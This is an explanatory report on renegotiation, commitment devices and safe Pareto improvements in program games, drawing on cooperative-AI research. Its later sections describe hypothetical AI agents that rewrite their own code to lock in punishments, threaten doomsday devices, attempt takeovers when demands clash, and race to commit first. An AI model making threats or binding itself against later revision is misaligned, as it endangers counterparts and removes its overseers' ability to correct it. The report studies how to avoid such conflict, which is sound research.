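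Ali and colleagues show that renegotiation does not reduce this limit. After cheating, a player does penance with the next partner they meet, who need not be the victim. The offender makes an effort of 10, which lowers their payoff by 100, while the partner makes none. Everyone then returns to normal. The offender's future cooperation with 10 partners is worth exactly 100, so the penance cancels all of its value. The partner gains 110 from the penance instead of the usual 10, so they have no reason to forgive the offender.

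Paying for a pardon would not help the offender much here. Skipping penance is worth 110 to the offender but leaves the partner 100 worse off, so the partner would demand at least 100 and the offender would gain at most 10.

Earlier work found that renegotiation weakens this kind of enforcement. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference from their result partly to that work's symmetric punishments, in which the innocent partner also suffers. The punishment they use leaves all other partnerships intact.

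The result changes when players see only what happens in their own partnerships, because an offender's next partner may not know that the offender owes penance. The usual threat is contagion, in which anyone who has seen a player cheat stops making an effort with every partner. Cooperation then breaks down across the community, but any two players who both know it has broken down would gain by secretly resuming it.

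Ali and colleagues let partners renegotiate based on what they both know. If one of them cheated the other first, the cheater does penance. But if each has heard of trouble elsewhere and both withhold effort at their first meeting since then, neither can be singled out, so they return to cooperating at the level two players could sustain alone. This weakens the original threat.

The table below lists the greatest efforts in the numerical example. The last column shows what the paper's renegotiation-proof agreement achieves, though a better agreement may exist.

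| Number of players | Everyone sees everything | Private information, no renegotiation | Private information, with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| 101 | 100 | 18.9 | 18.4 |

Renegotiation reduces effort by about 12 per cent in a group of 11 players and by less than 3 per cent in a group of 101. Ali and colleagues prove that the proportional loss disappears as the community grows. In both cases, hiding information does far more damage than renegotiation. This suggests that programs in a large group would benefit more from a shared record of offences than from a ban on pardons.

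The loss also disappears when one player deals with many others who only talk among themselves. If a firm fails to pay one worker, the others can hear about it and make the firm pay them for no work before they resume normal terms. Even if a worker and the firm cheat each other at the same time, only the firm needs to suffer for what it did elsewhere, so their new agreement can still leave the firm with nothing.

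Requiring more players to approve a rewrite makes any agreement harder to change. In Safronov and Strulovici's model for larger groups, a higher threshold lets more agreements survive, including more inefficient ones. With a simple majority, no agreement survives in some games.

### A private coin toss

A player may also refuse a new agreement because of something the proposer doesn't know. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) uses this idea to solve a problem that Fudenberg and Tirole analysed in 1990. An employer wants a worker to work hard but sees only the result, which also depends on luck. Pay must therefore depend on the result, although the worker dislikes the risk.

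Suppose a wage of w gives the worker √w units of satisfaction, and working hard takes away 1 unit. Hard work produces a good result with probability 3/4, and slacking does so with probability 1/4. The worker could get 10 units elsewhere. The cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile pays 132.25 for a good result and 90.25 for a bad one. The worker expects 10 units from it, and the employer pays 121.75 on average.

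Once the worker has made the effort, but before anyone knows the result, a fixed wage of just over 121 would be better for both, because the worker would avoid the risk and the employer would save a little money. But a worker who expects this offer has no reason to work hard. Fudenberg and Tirole found that, with the contracts they considered, the employer could no longer get the worker to work hard every time.

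Attar and colleagues' contract lets the worker respond to a new offer from the employer by privately asking for a coin toss. Only the worker learns the outcome. Winning raises the worker's expected satisfaction under the original contract from 10 to 11, and losing lowers it to 9. The worker can then accept the new offer or keep the original contract with its changed terms.

Suppose the employer offers the fixed wage of just over 121, which is worth about 10 to the worker. A worker who loses the toss accepts it. A worker who wins keeps the original contract, which now costs the employer 144.75 on average. The offer therefore costs the employer about 132.9 on average, compared with 121.75 for leaving the contract alone.

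A lower offer doesn't help the employer. Even the lowest wage that a losing worker would accept, just over 100, brings the average cost to about 122.4. An offer that every worker would accept would cost at least 144. The employer therefore makes no offer, and the worker has a reason to work hard.

When there is no offer, the toss is worth 10 on average, the same as leaving the contract alone, so the worker gains nothing by asking for it. When there is an offer worth 10, asking for the toss raises the worker's expected satisfaction to 10.5. The worker therefore has a reason to reveal the offer to the contract, and the employer doesn't need to report it.

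The employer must not learn the worker's choice or the outcome of the toss before making an offer, or the offer could depend on them. But a court may need to check them later. Attar and colleagues' contract therefore publishes both only if the original contract is carried out. A public blockchain can't send a worker a secret coin toss, so they also describe a version with a public toss in which the worker secretly chooses which side wins. The worker records this choice in encrypted form and reveals it later.

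The contract must also give the worker time to use the toss before answering an offer. In the earlier version of their paper, *Mediated Renegotiation* (2025), Attar and colleagues point to the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a person's ability to seek advice before signing a modified contract.

The employer can get around the basic design with a side contract that adds to the original instead of replacing it. The side contract pays only if the original pays its usual wages, so the worker does better to leave the toss alone and collect both. To counter this, Attar and colleagues propose paying the same wage for a bad result whatever the worker has reported, so that the employer cannot fully infer the report from the pay.

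The device is less useful for the earlier punishment worth 0.5 to each player. The lottery must also be worth 0.5 on average, so that the victim has no reason to ask for it when nobody has proposed a pardon. Because the victim can always get at least 0, the lottery can give 2 or more at most a quarter of the time. At least three-quarters of the time, the victim would prefer a pardon worth 2. Proposing one is therefore worth at least 1.5 to the offender, well above the 0.5 from not proposing one.

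The coin toss works for the employer because renegotiation would save less than 1 per cent of the average wage. It can't prevent a pardon that would make both players much better off. In program games, the programs read each other's code, so the victim's private choice would also have to be stored somewhere the other program and its owner couldn't read.

### Locking the code

A lock protects a wasteful punishment only if it prevents the parties from revising the program together as well as alone. Trusted hardware, blockchains and time delays limit later changes in different ways.

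*Conditional Recall* discusses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Through remote attestation, the hardware can give outsiders cryptographic proof that particular code is running inside one. This proof alone doesn't show that the owner will keep the program running or use the same one in the next round.

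*Conditional Recall* also describes programs that can run only once and then delete their secrets. These come closer to the single final submission of a standard program game. But researchers have found ways to extract information from trusted hardware by observing its timing and memory use, so the protection depends on the quality of the hardware and the code.

The same hardware could prevent renegotiation by hiding an offence until the punishment is over, but then the owners couldn't notice and correct a mistake in time.

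A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, where many computers keep a shared record of what it does. Attar and colleagues point out that many smart contracts have built-in ways to stop or change them, though people often regard them as impossible to renegotiate. Some let authorised people pause the contract in an emergency. Others keep their stored data while directing users to replacement code. A public record can show that a change happened, but it doesn't prevent the change.

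Even if nobody can edit the contract, other people may affect what it does. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the parties that order blockchain transactions can simulate other users' programs and place their own transactions just before or after them. A program that punishes refused proposals could therefore depend on whoever decides which proposal enters the record first. The program may also rely on information from outside the blockchain, such as whether a worker produced a good result, and locking the code can't guarantee that someone reports this honestly.

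Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to check that a commitment is still in force. Cryptographic proofs can show that a program ran correctly, but in 2023 they made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most systems instead relied on monitoring and penalties, which can fail when cheating is profitable enough. Sun and colleagues cite cases in which someone exploited this weakness and caused losses of $20 million.

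A time delay lets the owners revise their programs jointly, but the changes take effect later. Suppose the punishment is permanent mutual defection and a rewrite takes effect one round after the owners agree to it. If they agree on a pardon as soon as someone cheats, both still defect for one round before returning to cooperation. At δ = 0.5, this is just enough to deter cheating. With a delay of two rounds, the average payoff from cheating is 1.75, so the threat is more than enough to deter it.

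The delay must also apply to changes in the delay itself. Otherwise the owners could abolish it and pardon the offender at once. If shortening the delay takes as long as granting a pardon, no further clause is needed to protect it, even if no one would gain from refusing the change.

| Lock | What it can show about the code | How the outcome can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Particular code is running in protected hardware | The owner stops or replaces it, or someone breaks the protection |
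| Blockchain | The public code and a record of changes | Authorised people use built-in controls, or someone alters the order or outside information |
| Time delay | No approved change takes effect before a set time | The owners approve a change and wait |

Locks are expensive when punishment clauses operate by mistake. Suppose a typing error or a misreading sets off a clause with probability μ in each round and leads to permanent mutual defection that nobody can cancel. If neither player cheats, each can expect an average payoff of

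2(1 − μ)(1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − μ)).

At δ = 0.99 and μ = 0.01, this is about 1, so an error rate of 1 per cent halves the value of cooperating. If the owners can agree on a pardon that takes effect after one further round, each can expect about 1.96. The shorter punishment still deters cheating in this example, so a permanent lock removes almost half the benefit of cooperation without adding any needed deterrence.

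An emergency stop would allow quicker corrections, but if the two owners control it together, they can call any real offence a mistake and cancel the punishment. An outsider who controls it must be able to tell offences from mistakes, and must not take a share of the gains from a pardon. Attar and colleagues note a similar conflict in software maintenance, where delays give users time to leave before a harmful change but also slow urgent repairs.

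## Programs that renegotiate by design

Owners who fear that a punishment clause will go wrong can keep the power to waive the punishment, or they can write the waiver into the code. A renegotiation program combines a default program, which makes the demands or threats its owner would otherwise have submitted, with a routine that looks for a better outcome if the defaults would produce an inefficient one. The routine works while the programs run, so it can operate even when the owners submit their code only once.

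Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé designed these programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* to limit the damage when two parties make incompatible demands. They did not have punishment clauses in mind, but the routine responds to any inefficient outcome, including one that a punishment clause is meant to produce.

### Two demands for one meeting

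The main example is the Scheduling Game. Two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. Each assistant names one of three slots, and the meeting takes place only if both name the same one.

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

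Programs that read each other's code can still fail to meet. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit one of two programs. The stubborn one always names slot 2. The flexible one names slot 1 if it faces the program "always slot 1", and otherwise names slot 2. Submitting "always slot 1" gives player 1 a payoff of 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the stubborn one. Any other program gives player 1 at most 1 against either. So player 1 should submit "always slot 1" if the flexible program seems more than one-third likely.

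If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, both submit stubborn programs and get 0. This is a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs about the other's program. A Nash equilibrium would also require those beliefs to be correct, but here both players are wrong and don't find out until the programs have run.

### The renegotiation routine

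A safe Pareto improvement is a rule for changing the players' programs that leaves neither player worse off, whichever programs they started with, and leaves someone better off in at least one case. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who play a game through representatives. It is "safe" because nobody has to estimate what outcome the original programs would have produced.

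To build one, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give each program a renegotiation function, which takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both players. Suppose the players wrap their stubborn programs in the routine, and both functions replace every mismatch with slot 3 and leave successful meetings unchanged. Player 1's program then runs as follows.

| Step | In the Scheduling Game |
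|---|---|
| Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, run the default against it and stop. | It is, so the routine continues. |
| Work out what the two defaults would do against each other. | Slot 1 and slot 2, worth 0, 0 |
| Apply each player's renegotiation function to that outcome. | Both functions return slot 3. |
| If the results match, play this player's part of the new outcome. | Player 1 names slot 3. |
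| If they differ, play this player's part of the default outcome. | Not reached |

Player 2's program goes through the same steps, so the players meet in slot 3 and get 1 each. If player 2's function had replaced mismatches with slot 2, the results would have differed and both would have got 0.

Proposition 1 in the paper states that wrapping both players' programs with the same renegotiation function is a safe Pareto improvement. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the function either keeps the default outcome or replaces it with one that neither player likes less.

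It is harder to show that a player choosing alone would want the routine, because the other side might push harder if it sees a willingness to compromise. Proposition 2 therefore assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation. Each player is certain that, if renegotiation fails, the other program will treat a renegotiation program just as it would have treated the default inside it. The players' own defaults must likewise ignore whether the other side's default sits inside a renegotiation program.

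Given that assumption, adding the routine can never lower a player's payoff. If the other program has no such routine, it responds as it would to the default alone. If it has one but the two functions disagree, both programs play their defaults. If the functions agree, the result is at least as good as the default outcome. So for any subjective equilibrium in which somebody does not renegotiate, there is another, with the same beliefs, in which everybody does. The paper adds that indifferent players will choose to renegotiate, which seems reasonable when doing so has no downside.

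The result does not guarantee that their functions will agree. Player 1 might insist on slot 1 as the replacement and player 2 on slot 2, which would leave them no better off than before. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

### Accepting more than one outcome

To reduce the chance of a mismatch, each program can announce a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both programs play their defaults. The players have to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that they have no reason to disagree about which one, since a player who dislikes a rule can get the results they would have had under another rule by announcing a different set.

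In the Scheduling Game, player 1 might accept any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1. (Lotteries over the slots are allowed, so payoffs can fall between those in the table.) If player 2 sets the same limit on player 1's payoff, the best outcome both accept is 1, 1. If player 2 is instead willing to accept slot 1, player 1 gets 3, so protecting itself against a stubborn opponent doesn't stop player 1 from exploiting a generous one.

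The insurance has to depend on the opponent's program. Suppose that against one possible opponent, player 1's set leads to a lottery worth 1.8 to player 1 and 0.7 to player 2. If player 1 adds the outcome (1, 1) to the set against every opponent, the selection rule might select (1, 1) instead, leaving player 1 with 0.8 less. Against this opponent, player 1 can avoid the loss by adding only outcomes that give player 1 at least 1.8 and player 2 exactly 1.

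This is an example of what the paper calls a Pareto meet projection. It uses the Pareto meet minimum, which is each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. Every efficient outcome of the Scheduling Game is slot 1, slot 2 or a lottery between them, so the minimum is 1 for each player. A player's projection of a bad outcome contains the improvements that give both players at least this minimum but raise the opponent's payoff no more than necessary.

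From (0, 0), player 1's projection contains the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2's projection is the mirror image. The two projections share only the outcome (1, 1), so if both players add their projections, neither will ever get less than 1.

Theorem 3 generalizes this by showing that for any subjective equilibrium in which some player falls below the Pareto meet minimum, there is another, with the same beliefs, in which every player has added the projection and nobody falls below that minimum. The theorem needs the same kind of no-punishment assumption as before, extended to players who add their projections. It also requires that the selection rule never switch to an outcome worse for either player when the added outcomes are all at least as good for both as the current selection.

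The guarantee goes no further because a more generous player could end up worse off. If player 1 also accepted outcomes that gave player 2 more than 1, player 2 would have a reason to remove slot 1 from the acceptable set and hold out for those outcomes. The assumption that nobody responds to generosity by bargaining harder would then no longer be plausible.

Repeating the routine does not help. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that in bargaining problems there are always beliefs under which players end up barely above the minimum, even if they improve the outcome in each of many rounds. Each player concedes very little because they expect the other to give way almost completely in the last round. In the Scheduling Game, they might finish with 1.1 each, whereas a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have been worth 2 each.

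The guaranteed minimum is still valuable when conflict is far worse than surrender. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account of the result, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. The account also lists what the result requires, including that players commit independently and that everyone can see the commitments are real.

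### What happens to a punishment clause

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the routine affects a threat. The following calculation is not in these papers, but it uses only their definitions and the payoffs given earlier.

Suppose the players have agreed to each submit a match-or-defect program as the default, wrapped in the renegotiation routine. Assume for now that these programs compare only the defaults and ignore the wrapping. Two such programs cooperate, so the routine has nothing to improve. Now suppose player 1 deviates by wrapping "always defect" instead.

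Each program recognises the other as a renegotiation program and computes what both defaults would do. Player 2's default finds no match and defects, so the default outcome is 0, 0. So far the clause has worked as intended, but the routine then treats the punishment as a failed negotiation and tries to repair it.

If both functions replace the 0, 0 outcome with mutual cooperation, player 1 loses nothing by deviating, as with an even-handed pardon in a revision window. Player 1 gains by deviating if they instead replace it with a lottery worth 2.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. An offender who can predict player 2's function can copy it, so deterrence depends on which outcome that function substitutes for 0, 0.

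| Player 2's replacement for 0, 0 | Player 1 after deviating | Player 1's gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8/3, 0 | 8/3 | 2/3 |

An offender who has to guess takes a risk, because both players get 0 if their functions disagree. Asking for 2.5 is worthwhile only if player 2's function is more than 80 per cent likely to offer the same outcome, and asking for 8/3 only if the likelihood is more than 75 per cent.

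If both players use the same function and it always returns an efficient outcome, it can't strictly deter both of them from deviating. Every efficient outcome in the prisoner's dilemma gives at least one player a payoff of 2 or more, and that player loses nothing by deviating. This is because the function takes only the outcome as input, so it returns the same result from (0, 0) whichever player caused it.

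Acceptable sets can remove most of the waste from mistaken punishment while keeping a small deterrent. Suppose each player accepts any improvement that gives the other at most 1.9. If a typing error sets off the punishment clause, the best outcome in both sets is 1.9 each, which the players can reach by cooperating with probability 0.95 and defecting together otherwise. Each then loses 0.1 from the error instead of 2. A deliberate offender also gets at most 1.9, and so still loses at least 0.1 by cheating. This works as long as nobody adds a further routine to renegotiate the remaining 5 per cent chance of joint defection.

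Theorem 3 does not require the players to be more lenient in the prisoner's dilemma. The efficient outcomes include those in which one player defects alone, so the Pareto meet minimum is −1 for each player. Either player can secure more than that by defecting, so the theorem's guarantee has no effect here. Player 2's projection of (0, 0) contains only outcomes that give player 1 exactly 0, so the deterrent keeps its full strength if player 2 adds nothing else to the acceptable set.

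Proposition 2 is a bigger problem for deterrence. If player 2 expects some opponents to defect and insist on 2.5, accepting their terms brings 0.5 instead of 0, so player 2 should accept, taking player 1's choice as given. But an opponent who expects player 2 to accept has a reason to defect and insist on 2.5. The proposition cannot show this effect because it holds beliefs fixed while each player chooses.

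### A clause that punishes the routine

The ordinary match-or-defect program unintentionally violates the no-punishment assumption. It compares the other program's whole text with its own, so it defects against a renegotiation program even if that program's default is an exact copy of the match-or-defect program.

The mismatch is worse for player 2 than mutual defection. Suppose player 1 submits the ordinary program and player 2 wraps an identical copy in the routine. Player 2's program detects that player 1's is not a renegotiation program and runs the default against it. The default cooperates because player 1's program matches its own text. Player 1's program defects because player 2's contains extra code. Player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets −1.

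So two players who have wrapped ordinary match-or-defect programs are not in equilibrium, because either could gain 1 by removing the wrapping. The defaults must ignore the wrapping, as in the calculation above. FairBot should have less trouble with the wrapping because it doesn't compare texts.

A programmer could also include this intolerance on purpose. A clause that defects against any program with a renegotiation routine discourages players from including one, much as penalising the proposer discourages requests for a pardon. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1 will submit either the ordinary match-or-defect program or a renegotiation program that defects by default and accepts 2, 2. Only an exact copy of the ordinary program earns more than 0 against it, so player 2 should submit the ordinary program if player 1 seems more likely than not to submit it, and the clause stays in use.

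DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé defend their assumption by saying that players have no apparent reason to treat a renegotiation program differently when it doesn't treat them differently. That seems right in a bargaining problem. But a player who relies on deterrence does have a reason, because tolerating renegotiation reduces what others lose by breaking the agreement. The assumption is therefore much stronger in games where players need to punish each other.

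### When a softer landing encourages higher demands

Bargaining has a similar problem. A safe Pareto improvement helps both players whatever their defaults, but expecting the improvement may lead them to choose different defaults.

Suppose that in the Scheduling Game there is only a 20 per cent chance that player 2's program is the flexible one. Without the routine, player 1 earns 0.6 on average by demanding slot 1 and 1 by giving way, so player 1 gives way. If the routine sends a mismatch to slot 3, demanding slot 1 earns 3 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average. Demanding slot 1 is then better than giving way, however small the chance that player 2 is flexible.

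If player 2 is stubborn and player 1 changes its mind, they move from slot 2, where player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3, to slot 3, where each gets 1. Player 2 loses 2 because of a procedure that was supposed to be safe. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks when they bear less of the loss.

One remedy is to improve all the outcomes together, so that the players' incentives stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, do this in a version of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. The players first make symbolic choices, and they commit to actions and payments that depend on the result. Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The table compares this with a cruder repair, added for this report, that only makes the collision less harmful.

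| | Original game | Only the collision repaired | All payoffs rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Chance that each dares when both randomise | 1/6 | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Each player's expected payoff | 2.67 | 2.2 | 3.83 |

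The last two rows describe the equilibrium in which both players randomise. When only the collision becomes milder, they dare so much more often that both end up worse off than in the original game. Rescaling leaves the probability of daring at 1/6 and raises both expected payoffs. The game also has equilibria in which one player always dares and the other always swerves, and the crude repair makes no difference in those.

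Rescaling requires some way to improve the other outcomes. In this version of Chicken, player 2 has an extra action that no sensible player would choose but that gives player 1 a payoff of 8. If player 1 is due to win, player 2 takes that action and player 1 gives 3 of that payoff to player 2 in return, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. A renegotiation program that repairs only failures doesn't change the successful outcomes, so it has to deal with moral hazard in some other way.

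### Conditions for taking part

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) proposes that counterparts should take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. DiGiovanni wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.

In one of the agenda's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. Agent A demands a 50 per cent share of those values. Agent B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands, but if these clash, each agent attempts a takeover without the device. Removing this punishment clause is better for both agents, provided A would not have demanded less under the threat of the device.

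The agenda suggests two ways to state the condition precisely. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. In effect, the agent raised its demand because it expected the counterpart's participation to soften the outcome.

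Participation independence is easy to satisfy when players submit programs simultaneously. Neither player can adjust to the other's choice, and the routine starts from the same default demands whether or not the other program renegotiates. A player who joins therefore has no worse a bargaining position than one who refuses. This and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each player willing to take part.

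Participation independence alone does not protect a punishment clause. If a defecting default counts as a higher demand, player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma can satisfy participation independence by wrapping "always defect" and submitting it whatever player 2 does. Foreknowledge independence rules this out by requiring player 1 to submit the default that would have been best had player 1 known that player 2 would not renegotiate. That default is the match-or-defect program, so the punishment clause deters again.

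This is hard to check. Player 2's program can determine from player 1's code how player 1's program would respond to other programs, but not which program player 1 would have written with different expectations, because those expectations are not in the code.

The agenda considers the order in which AI developers make decisions. An agent might first adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise target what the agent originally cared about. For example, an agent might come to care about keeping a worthless painting intact. Someone who would have threatened its owner's property can threaten the painting instead, and if they carry out the threat, the owner loses nothing of value. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a version in which the agent gives both kinds of threat equal weight and responds to them in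 the same way. The agent's counterpart also has to believe that the new goal is genuine.

An agent that adopts the goal before deciding what to demand has something to lose if a threat is carried out, so it has no reason to demand more than before. If it sets its demands first, it has no stake in the painting when it does so and can be aggressive. Participation independence may not require as much care about this order, so DiGiovanni wants to know whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The agenda contains no precise argument that it is, though some researchers think it matters. An agent whose demands satisfy foreknowledge independence will not provoke extra conflict with counterparts who refuse to take part.

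The agenda also reports a flaw in the set-valued programs. They offer the Pareto meet minimum as a fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively it bargains, so an opponent has little to lose by asking for more. DiGiovanni proposes offering the fallback only to opponents that don't respond to it by bargaining harder. An opponent that did bargain harder would then lose the fallback, which would also better support the no-punishment assumption. The change looks straightforward, but the agenda leaves the formal proof to future work.

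Even a conditional offer relies on agents responding to the details of each other's programs. An agent that fears being exploited through those details might look only at whether its counterpart renegotiates at all, and demand more from everyone who does. Careful counterparts would then face higher demands because of the reputation of careless ones. Surrogate goals might reduce the need to check how a program would have behaved in other circumstances, since a counterpart would only have to verify the change of goal, but the agenda treats this as an open question too.

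All the published guarantees assume that players commit independently. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests the core argument holds without this assumption, but the details still need checking. An agent that commits first and announces it may be able to influence what the others choose, including whether they leave any room to renegotiate.

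## Revisable code and commitment races

Players may bargain away a threat they can still rewrite, so each can gain by giving up the freedom to revise, provided the other has not already done so. A commitment race occurs when agents try to bind themselves first so that others have to adapt.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that advanced AI systems could get caught in such races and make disastrous commitments too early.

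### How knowing more can weaken a bargainer

The warning is about agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, because once a threat is in place, resisting would leave them worse off than giving in.

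The standard example is Chicken. In the version below, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver who swerves ends up in a hedge and loses 20.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −100, −100 | 10, −20 |
| Player 1 swerves | −20, 10 | −20, −20 |

Suppose player 2 submits a program that reads player 1's code and makes the best reply. Against a program that always dares, the best reply is to swerve and lose 20 instead of 100. If player 1 knows this, they will submit "always dare" and get 10, so player 1 decides the outcome. If player 2's program couldn't read the code, player 1 would have to worry about a collision.

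Which agent moves first in a commitment race depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on when it acts. An agent that predicts its opponent's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the opponent acts a year later.

This gives agents a reason to stop thinking early. More thought would improve an agent's commitment, but it might also reveal something about the other side that the agent would then have to accommodate. All would do better if everyone waited, but each does better by committing first.

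In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

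The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ a good deal. Suppose agent 2 can have 10 as long as agent 1 takes no more than 5, and loses 2 for every unit that agent 1 takes beyond that. The Nash solution gives 5 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.67. If each agent has committed to fight for the solution that favours it, they will fight, even though both meant only to defend themselves.

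Brutal threats and costly fights may be fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could differ. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system could do so by altering its code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against and less restrained by concern for their reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

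A commitment also works only if the other player knows about it. If player 2 drives blindfolded, player 1 gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. But wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because the driver must then act on a guess made beforehand. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they will collide.

### The choice between locked and revisable code

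Flexibility can undo a threat even when nobody proposes a pardon, as *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) shows. Two members take turns making proposals, and a proposal of size x gives the proposer x and costs the other member x. The other member can veto it at a cost of c. Someone who accepts x now will receive x when the roles reverse, so accepting every proposal costs

x − δx + δ²x − … = x/(1 + δ).

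If a veto leads to permanent punishment, in which members make only empty proposals and get nothing, a member will accept any x up to c(1 + δ). With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, for example, the limit is 0.9.

During the punishment, a proposer who is supposed to make an empty proposal could ask for 0.5 instead, and the other member would let it pass because they would lose just as much by vetoing it. The punishment therefore fails. It works if the only proposals allowed are 0.9 and the empty one. The other member would then veto a request for 0.9 during the punishment, so nobody gains by deviating.

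That restriction binds both members. In a commitment race, each agent wants to restrict only itself and hopes that the other will remain flexible.

Suppose the two drivers can lock their programs on "dare" or keep them revisable. If both programs stay revisable, the drivers agree to stop their cars and get 5 each. If only one driver locks, the other swerves.

| | Player 2 locks | Player 2 stays revisable |
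|---|---|---|
| Player 1 locks | −100, −100 | 10, −20 |
| Player 1 stays revisable | −20, 10 | 5, 5 |

The choice between locking and revising is another game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one player locks and the other gives way, and the player who locks gets 30 more than the one who gives way. If one player can lock visibly before the other acts, that player will do so and get 10.

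If the players choose at the same time and neither has a way to claim the better role, there is also an equilibrium in which both randomise. Let p be the probability that the other player locks. Locking is worth 10 − 110p and staying revisable is worth 5 − 25p, so they are equal when p = 1/17. Both players then lock in the same game about once in 289 games. Each gets about 3.53 on average, compared with 5 if locks did not exist.

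Collisions account for less than a quarter of this loss. Most of it comes from the more frequent cases where one player locks, the other ends up in the hedge, and they miss the agreement worth 10 in total.

A good agreement between revisable players makes locking less tempting. If they couldn't reach an agreement and got −20 each, the probability of locking would rise from 1/17 to 3/11, and both would lock in about one game in 13. So the ability to renegotiate gives a player something to exploit by locking first, but it also gives both players something to lose by locking.

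Locks can also be partial. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studied two players who announce demands for shares of a pie and incur a penalty if they later back down. In the simplest version, a player who accepts less than the announced demand loses k times the shortfall. If k is 1 for both, player 1's equilibrium share can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. If player 1's k rises to 3, the range becomes 3/5 to 4/5. A player whose demand is harder to revise therefore has more bargaining power, like a union leader who would lose the job by settling for less than promised.

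If player 2's k also rises to 3, the range becomes 3/7 to 4/7. Neither player has an advantage any more, but they can no longer agree on some of the more unequal divisions. In all these cases, the players make compatible demands and waste nothing, because each knows how much the other would lose by backing down.

One way to stop the race is to make commitments binding only when everyone agrees to them. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents that first propose their own actions, then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit to the joint plan. If every agent commits, they carry out the plan; otherwise, each remains free to act as it likes. Nobody can gain by committing first because a commitment made alone has no effect.

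This arrangement makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and the trained agents also earned more than several alternatives in other tests. But it prevents a commitment race only if agents have no other way to lock their code unilaterally.

### Demands locked before anyone can check

A lock is most dangerous when the other side discovers it too late. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock before either has checked, so they are stuck with demands that total 120 per cent. A safe Pareto improvement could make the conflict less harmful, provided neither system has also ruled that out.

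An obvious remedy is to make the commitments revocable, so that each system demands 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center doubts that this would always work. A system might reason that its counterpart will demand more if it knows the system will back down, and so decide to keep its own demand unconditional.

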